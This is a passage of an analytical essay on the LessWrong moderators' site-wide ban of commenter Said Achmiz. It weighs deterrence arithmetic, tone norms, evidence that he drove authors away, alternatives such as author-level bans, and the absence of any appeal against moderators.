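Habryka also borrows an argument from the economics of crime. A penalty deters an offense only if it is greater than G/p, where G is the offender's gain and p is the chance of getting caught. Habryka thinks veiled aggression is much harder to catch than open aggression, and harder still to prove to a skeptical audience, so the penalty has to be larger when moderators do catch it. The argument doesn't depend on which kind of aggression does more harm, and he isn't sure which does.

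The formula assumes that everyone who gets caught is guilty, which is what people dispute when a comment is ambiguous. The table assumes that the gain from a veiled insult is 10 units and that moderators mistake an honest question for an insult 2% of the time. It shows how large the penalty must be as insults become harder to catch, and the resulting average penalty per honest questioner.

| Chance of catching a veiled insult | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest questioner at that penalty |
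|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 |
| 5% | 200 | 4 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 |

In the last row, honest questions carry the same average penalty as insults, so the penalty no longer gives anyone a reason to prefer honesty. If q is the chance of punishing an honest question, the penalty has to exceed G/(p − q) to make insults the worse choice. When p is 10% and q is 2%, the minimum rises from 100 to 125. When p equals q, no penalty is large enough. Mistakes can also make up a large share of the punishments. If one in five ambiguous comments is really an insult, and moderators punish 10% of the insults and 2% of the honest questions, about 44% of the comments they punish are honest questions.

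Habryka can reply that he was judging years of comments, and that moderators are less likely to misread a whole pattern than a single remark. That is reasonable if they judge each comment independently, but they may not, because people who expect Achmiz to sneer are more likely to read a comment as a sneer. The deterrence argument can justify a harsher penalty for an intentional insult, but it cannot help moderators establish that the insult was intentional.

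### Tone, persistence and open scorn

Habryka drew three guidelines from the case. The first makes commenters partly responsible for the subtext others read into their words. Occasional misreadings don't matter, but a commenter bears some of the blame if many people consistently take their comments to mean something other than what the commenter claims, especially when the misreading helps the commenter in a conflict. Moderators may act on the overall tone without showing which words produced it. Habryka admits that this is in tension with the value LessWrong places on judging a claim separately from what it implies about anyone's status, and says he has no perfect resolution.

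The second guideline is not to win arguments by outlasting opponents. Someone with hours to spare each day can get their way in almost any forum while staying polite. Habryka thinks a user who asks many questions that the moderators find of little value probably does more harm than good, though he accepts that pressing someone on a crucial point is sometimes worthwhile. Under the third guideline, people get more leeway if they have done other useful work for the site, as Achmiz had.

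Davis objects that these principles amount to the moderators' own judgment, and that the moderators punish scorn whether a critic hides it or not. Habryka wrote that he could handle disdain "if it was carried openly". But when Davis wrote in July 2025 that the moderators should not pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that using such language in other threads would lead to a ban. Habryka has also written that part of his job is to steer what people on LessWrong are rude about. Davis concludes that the real rule is to protect the feelings and reputations of insiders.

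The two positions can be reconciled, since a forum can allow harsh judgments while forbidding both insinuation and abuse. But according to Davis, Habryka refused to explain which kinds of open aggression he would accept, so critics had to guess. Davis's rebuttal is evidence that Habryka allows some, since in it Davis declared "extreme disdain and disrespect" for the entire moderation team, and a moderator stayed to debate it at length. Jimmy thought the rebuttal was a good example of permissible aggression, but said few people have the skill and time to write like that.

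### The Royal Society

That moderator was Vaniver, who sits on Lightcone's board and reported being "sad but weakly supportive" about the ban. Vaniver cites the Royal Society, the scientific body founded in London in 1660. Its members understood the world much better than earlier groups had, and Vaniver thinks one reason is that they took manners and each other's feelings seriously. They wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying data, so they gave feelings some weight, though not the most. Vaniver thinks that Davis and Achmiz give some of these concerns no weight, and that a good forum has to enforce a minimum of social graces.

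Davis attributed the Royal Society's success to the experimental method, and pointed to the Society's motto, which means "take no one's word for it". On this view, you have to refuse to take a contributor's word even if that makes him sad. Vaniver replied that nobody can check everything personally, so scientists also need ways to decide whom to trust. A commenter who had read sources from the period said the Society designed its etiquette so that gentlemen could check one another's experiments without questioning anyone's honor, by reporting only that their own attempt had given a different result. This supports Vaniver's claim that manners mattered, but these manners existed to make checking easier.

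The Royal Society example can therefore count in Achmiz's favor. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote that his comments moved LessWrong closer to the Royal Society, and estimated in 2025 that banning him would make the site about 5% less valuable to her. Davis pointed out that the Society's rules seem to be a stronger reason to ban Davis, who openly calls people liars, than to ban Achmiz, who asks for examples. Vaniver had no complete answer and acknowledged relying mainly on one historian. Davis gives the history little weight compared with years of productive work with Achmiz.

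Davis and Vaniver also disagree about how people learn to take criticism. Davis would require everyone to take it and let them work out how. In 2008 Davis attacked another commenter unfairly and received a harsh public rebuke, which hurt but taught a lasting lesson. Vaniver thinks the question for a forum is which environment produces the most people who welcome correction, and doubts that Achmiz's presence helped. Davis's experience shows that a harsh rebuke can work on someone determined to stay, but not how many others would have left.

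### Why did these threads escalate?

Anna Salamon, who has run the Center for Applied Rationality, commented under Davis's post that she had found Achmiz's presence valuable. But she wanted to know why he was involved in so many long threads that exhausted the moderators, and she set out three hypotheses.

Salamon's first hypothesis is that some people can't bear to see their cherished beliefs challenged in public, and the site lets them make so much trouble that the challenges stop. This is roughly Davis's view. If it is correct, LessWrong has given up something important, although Salamon concedes that the moderators may not have been able to keep it. She doesn't think this hypothesis explains the Hoffman thread, but it may explain others.

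Her second hypothesis, which is close to Habryka's view, is that anyone who knows the site's ideas well can overwhelm an author with questions, and that Achmiz did so often and without enough judgment about when it was worthwhile. If so, the ban sacrificed none of the forum's ideals.

Salamon's tentative best guess is that two LessWrong norms conflict. Writers should be able to build their concepts from parts that others can check, but they also need to use concepts that they find useful and can't yet define. In her account, Achmiz would pick out such a concept and ask what sounded like a beginner's question. The author would offer a rough description meant to help a friendly newcomer, then have to defend it as if it were a precise definition. Salamon compares this to what Socrates did in Athens. She thinks that if Achmiz had openly challenged the concept from the start, authors could more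 easily have admitted that they couldn't define it but still found it useful, and fewer threads would have escalated. Under her first hypothesis, an open challenge would have made little difference, because those authors would have objected to any criticism of the belief.

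## Was a site-wide ban needed, and who can overrule the moderators?

Even if Achmiz was to blame for the long threads, a milder measure might have been enough. That depends on how much harm he did, and to whom. In a footnote to *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that Achmiz had drawn by far the most complaints of any user, and that many top authors named him as a top reason they didn't want to post or comment. Arnold ranked him similarly in 2023. In these statements, neither moderator said how many people had complained.

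### Did he drive authors away?

In June 2025 Achmiz asked which useful authors he had discouraged. Habryka guessed more than half of those with over ten posts that Achmiz had commented on. He named Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself, and added "dozens of others."

Davis checked some of these names. Alexander replied that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz, and that he had heard Achmiz was very confrontational but couldn't remember any dealings with him. Habryka answered that he and Alexander had discussed LessWrong's comment sections around 2019, that Achmiz's name had come up, and that Alexander had probably forgotten. When Davis asked again in 2026, Alexander said he didn't remember and basically trusted Habryka. Alexander may have complained, but he seems unlikely to have been avoiding the site because of someone he could barely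 recall.

In an October 2018 comment, Falkovich had told Achmiz that he used to dislike Achmiz's disagreeable manner, but that his feelings "flipped entirely" once he learned it was deliberate. Habryka called this case complicated. He remembered the subject coming up in a conversation with Falkovich, plausibly before that comment. If so, the complaint was more than six years old when Habryka cited it, and Falkovich had since publicly withdrawn it. Davis could not reach Yudkowsky.

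Davis also collected what authors had said publicly. Curated posts are ones that the moderators select to feature.

| Author | Karma | Curated posts | Public statements about Achmiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | over 14,000 | 16 | Withheld a post from LessWrong because of him |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | 22,800 | 12 | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | 5,700 | 2 | Felt a strong sense of sneering, and thanked the moderators for the ban |
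| DirectedEvolution | 12,500 | none | Named him as one of three people who made the site worse, but opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort |
| Lucas Gloor | 4,000 | none | Found his questions very off-putting in 2023, but thought author-level bans a good solution |

A year later Gloor added that he had liked several of Achmiz's comments since then and remembered none that bothered him.

Hoffman's case shows how a complaint can grow as people pass it on. Salamon told Davis that Habryka had blamed Hoffman's 2018 argument with Achmiz about "Zetetic Explanation" for much of Hoffman's absence. *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (Hoffman, 2025) denies that the argument was a major reason and mainly blames the moderators' handling of Hoffman's conflict with Sabien. Hoffman at first thought the argument might have been the final push, but changed his mind after Davis pointed out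 that he had published 21 more posts over almost two years. Habryka replied that he had only guessed, in a private four-hour conversation, that Achmiz played a "non-trivial role," and he stood by that guess.

Hoffman thought Achmiz's demands for rigor lacked a sense of proportion, and in 2018 he had told Habryka that he would delete any comment by Achmiz that annoyed him. But he called the ban "stupid" because he thought other commenters did more damage by siding with whoever had power and writing foolish things that upset nobody.

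Public statements probably understate the harm, because authors who leave seldom explain why, and anyone who named Achmiz risked another enormous thread. The record does show that several established authors found Achmiz unpleasant and that at least one kept a post off the site because of him. Habryka's stronger claim, that many top authors stayed away mainly because of Achmiz, depends on private reports, and the ones Davis could check were weaker than Habryka had suggested.

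Salamon, however, wrote in the discussion under *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* that she felt a little safer when Achmiz commented in certain threads she had been afraid to join. She had been drafting a series of posts for years, and wanted to publish them on LessWrong partly because she expected him to check whether they made sense. A count of authors lost would also need to include any who are discouraged by his absence.

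Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis correctly replies that if Achmiz really threatened the site, authors should have been complaining, so a lack of complaints would be evidence against Habryka's theory. Habryka doesn't need the complaints as a reason for the ban, but they are one of the few ways anyone else can test his judgment.

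### Could author-level bans have been enough?

Eight users had already banned Achmiz from their own posts. Davis thinks the ability to do this solved the problem, since authors who disliked Achmiz's comments could stop receiving them while everyone else could still read them. Habryka's main objection is that authors who banned Achmiz had to face his public criticism.

Davis went through what Achmiz had written elsewhere on the site after such bans. Achmiz had argued that authors could abuse the ban tool to suppress critics, noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion, posted a comment that the software had blocked, and answered people who were talking about him. He had also examined another user's history of banning people, but stopped when a moderator told him to. Davis considers all of this reasonable. But his list leaves out the accusation of cowardice that Habryka described, which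 is more likely than anything on the list to make an author hesitate.

A commenter called it disingenuous to offer authors a ban as an easy remedy while making it hard for them to use. Davis answered that Twitter users can block someone but can't stop that person from saying the block was wrong, and that LessWrong should work the same way. On this view, authors are entitled to control their own comment sections but have no right to do so without criticism. Habryka wants authors to have more protection. A rule against insulting authors over a ban would have met much of his concern while leaving Achmiz free to criticize the tool, although the moderators would have had to decide what counted as an insult.

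Habryka's other concern is that a small group dominates the voting deep in these threads. A site-wide ban takes away the banned user's votes as well as their comments. But Habryka says the team could limit someone's votes separately, and that this problem alone would not make him want to ban anyone. Removing Achmiz's votes would also leave his supporters' votes in place.

The moderators can dominate a thread in the same way. When Achmiz and Vaniver discussed the wording of the ban announcement, Achmiz complained that moderators were strongly downvoting his answers. Vaniver asked colleagues and, after someone queried the database, concluded that most of the downvotes came from moderators. One user who also had a 10-point vote said they almost never used it, because they didn't trust their own judgment enough to influence a discussion so much without being accountable. Habryka told that user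 to vote more.

### What the team could have tried first

The easiest option was to tell more people about author-level bans, as Davis suggested in July 2025, a month before the site-wide ban. Habryka wrote that the team had encouraged authors to moderate their own posts, but at least one long-standing user learned of the tool only from Davis's rebuttal in 2026. The number eight is therefore hard to interpret, since it could mean that few authors objected strongly to Achmiz or that many who did had never heard of author-level bans.

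Some authors could not ban anyone from their own posts. Authors now need 50 karma to ban someone from their Personal posts, but still need 2,000 for Frontpage posts. All five authors in the table could have banned Achmiz from any of their posts, but a promising newcomer whose first post reached the Frontpage could not, although newcomers are probably the easiest authors to discourage. Davis suggested lowering or dropping the thresholds, and said no moderator seemed to have punished anyone for banning too many people.

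Achmiz proposed an ignore button, which GreaterWrong already has. The button would spare an author from reading Achmiz, but not from worrying about what readers make of an unanswered question. Arnold had suggested in 2023 that if an author downvoted Achmiz several times, the software could tell them that many other authors had found his comments unhelpful. Habryka considered but rejected a permanent warning on Achmiz's profile because it would create lasting hostility, an objection that is weaker against a private alert.

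Salamon's proposal comes closest to meeting Habryka's concerns. The team would have banned Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and let individual authors lift the ban. She pointed out that an author might realize only after a long and tiring exchange that they should have banned him at the start. A default ban would have protected authors who didn't know they could ban him, and spared the rest from having to do it publicly. Those who valued his criticism, including Salamon and Davis, could still have had it, a choice the site-wide ban took away. He could still have written about other people's posts on his own page, and Salamon thought a reasonable moderator might object to that too.

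### Why there is no court

Habryka considered appointing a panel of judges for serious cases, with fixed terms and substantial independence. He decided against it because good judges would be hard to find and expensive, and because committee members rarely put in enough effort when nobody holds them personally responsible for the result. He also thinks organizations often use committees to make decisions easier to defend rather than better. He wants people to be able to argue with the person who made a decision, and that person to be able to change their mind on the spot.

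He promised several safeguards in place of a court. He would encourage colleagues who disagreed to publish their views, wait at least a few days before banning an established contributor, and make past decisions easier to find. He would also almost always let the affected person publish a defense on the site. He kept the promise to wait. By mid-July 2025 he had said he would probably ban Achmiz and had asked for counterarguments, and he announced the ban on 22 August. Achmiz also got his two weeks to reply.

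Habryka was still not an impartial judge. He had argued with Achmiz for years, considered himself one of the authors Achmiz had discouraged, and based the decision largely on his own experience with Achmiz. That experience taught him things an outsider would not have known, but it also made him a party to the dispute. Even one independent reader could have told him whether the contempt he saw in the disputed threads was obvious to someone without that history.

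Vaniver had suggested something like the ostracism of ancient Athens, in which citizens first voted on whether to exile anyone and then wrote down a name. This would have shown whether most users wanted Achmiz gone, which Vaniver admitted the team could not claim to know. But Vaniver saw that voters would know less about the case than the moderators, that a thousand voters could together spend more time on it than the moderators had, and that users would start forming factions. A survey would have at least partly avoided the factions and still tested the claim that Achmiz was widely unwelcome.

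Achmiz offered his own forum, Data Secrets Lox, as an example of an owner giving up power. He pays for it and controls its database, but he doesn't choose the moderators, and they have temporarily banned him from it. He argued that owning a site doesn't require ruling it, though he didn't think LessWrong should copy this system. Habryka replied that whoever sets up such a system is still responsible for its results, which he didn't think were especially good.

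### Who can remove Habryka?

According to Habryka, people who dislike a decision can complain to the team, write about it on the site, or leave, preferably loudly. They can also try to get him fired, by persuading Yudkowsky to make someone else head moderator or persuading Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. He concedes that this process is less clear than he would like.

In July 2025 Habryka listed the board as himself, Vaniver and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. According to Davis, Vaniver was still a member in May 2026. Habryka thought that Yudkowsky could "probably" override him. He also thought he would have to give way if several leading figures in the rationality community, such as Alexander and the writer Gwern, agreed that he had made a very bad mistake. Another user disputed whether two of the people he named as leading figures led the community.

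This gives members little chance of reversing a particular ban. Two of the three board members Habryka listed had taken part in the case. Habryka made the decision, and Vaniver was consulted and weakly supported it. The board could dismiss Habryka, but someone who thinks he runs the site well and got one case wrong is unlikely to want that. Habryka says there is no higher appeal. Vaniver argued that the team still has to persuade people, because Habryka could not go on running LessWrong if enough of the people it depends on disapproved. That limits the team's ability to keep making bad decisions, but it does little for one banned user.

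### The question Habryka unlisted

Open dissent matters more when there is no appeal, and Habryka had told readers that they could write a post disagreeing with a decision. On 2 September 2025, a user named Sting posted the question "Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?" Habryka unlisted the post, so that only people with the link could find it, and moved the question to the comments under the ban announcement. It had 48 karma from 19 votes.

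Habryka didn't want a series of posts reopening the case. He had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement so that newcomers would find the context in one place, and he feared that further posts would take him another hundred hours. When Sting objected that the question met the criteria for a Personal post, Habryka replied that the team routinely merged and moved discussions.

In May 2026 Davis searched for unlisted posts and found 80. They included test pages, information about the site, mathematical appendices, and 11 posts that broke the policy on AI writing. Davis found no other case in which moderators had unlisted a Personal post by an established human author against the author's wishes. Davis used an AI model to sort the results, and the search could not find posts that moderators had unlisted and later restored, but the search is still good evidence that Habryka's action was unusual.

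Keeping a discussion together is a reasonable aim, and Sting's question remained readable. But Sting was asking for evidence of one of the least well-supported claims in the announcement, and the person who had made that claim decided where people could discuss it. He could have left the post up and linked to his earlier answers. The moderators do allow strong dissent, since Davis's rebuttal stayed up as a full post, but a user who wants to raise one narrow question can't be sure of the same treatment.

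### Is leaving a real alternative?

Habryka said he felt comfortable governing with few checks because people could stop using LessWrong and go to the many other places to read and discuss ideas. Davis contrasts this with Habryka's plan for the 2017 relaunch, which quoted Salamon's argument that rationalists needed one shared conversation, in a place where everyone could assume that the others had read the same important posts. Davis accepts that people who build a website may have a right to run it as they like, but objects to their presenting it sometimes as the whole community's home and sometimes as their own forum.

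The two positions conflict more as the site succeeds. If LessWrong becomes the place where everyone talks, an author who leaves loses most of the audience, and the threat of leaving restrains the moderators less. Another user told Habryka that nowhere else was comparable for certain topics. He answered that he had not meant that people lose little by leaving, only that hardly anyone depends on LessWrong for their basic needs. This is true, but it doesn't show that the freedom to leave can replace an appeal.

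Members had argued about the same problem in 2023, after Ruby described the team's approach as "Rule of Man," meaning that it relied more on moderators' judgment than on written law. One commenter objected that law, however flawed, gives people a standard for showing that an official has made a mistake. Ruby then said the label might be a mistake, and that moderators answered to an ideal of good discussion that anyone could invoke against them. Another commenter replied that the judges of the Inquisition also sincerely served an ideal, and that laws are useful because they limit what officials may do in an ideal's name. Habryka wanted some limits on moderators, but thought a forum should be held to roughly the same standard as a company, which can dismiss someone who has broken no clear rule. He wasn't very confident about this.

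Salamon says the moderators have, and deserve, the "mandate of heaven," because she expects any realistic replacement to be worse. She also thinks they need the power to ban someone who keeps causing trouble without breaking an explicit rule. But she would have decided this case differently, and still weakly disagrees with the ban after allowing for how much more time the team has spent on it. Davis compared her opening declaration of support to a loyalty pledge, and argued that a long-standing member's place in a public forum should not depend on one team's taste. Salamon's distinction between the moderators' authority and their decisions is still useful, because members can use it to call a ban a mistake without asking for new management.

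Nearly all these critics are members, and several have a personal stake. Davis is Achmiz's friend, and Hoffman has his own grievance against the moderators. Jessica Taylor expected the ban to make the site less valuable to her, and considers Achmiz far above average at specific criticism. These critics know what the site lost, but they can't show how its governance looks to people who don't depend on it. Davis still posts on LessWrong because everyone else does, but now treats it like Twitter, as a service for reaching readers, and advises other writers to keep the main copies of their work on their own blogs.
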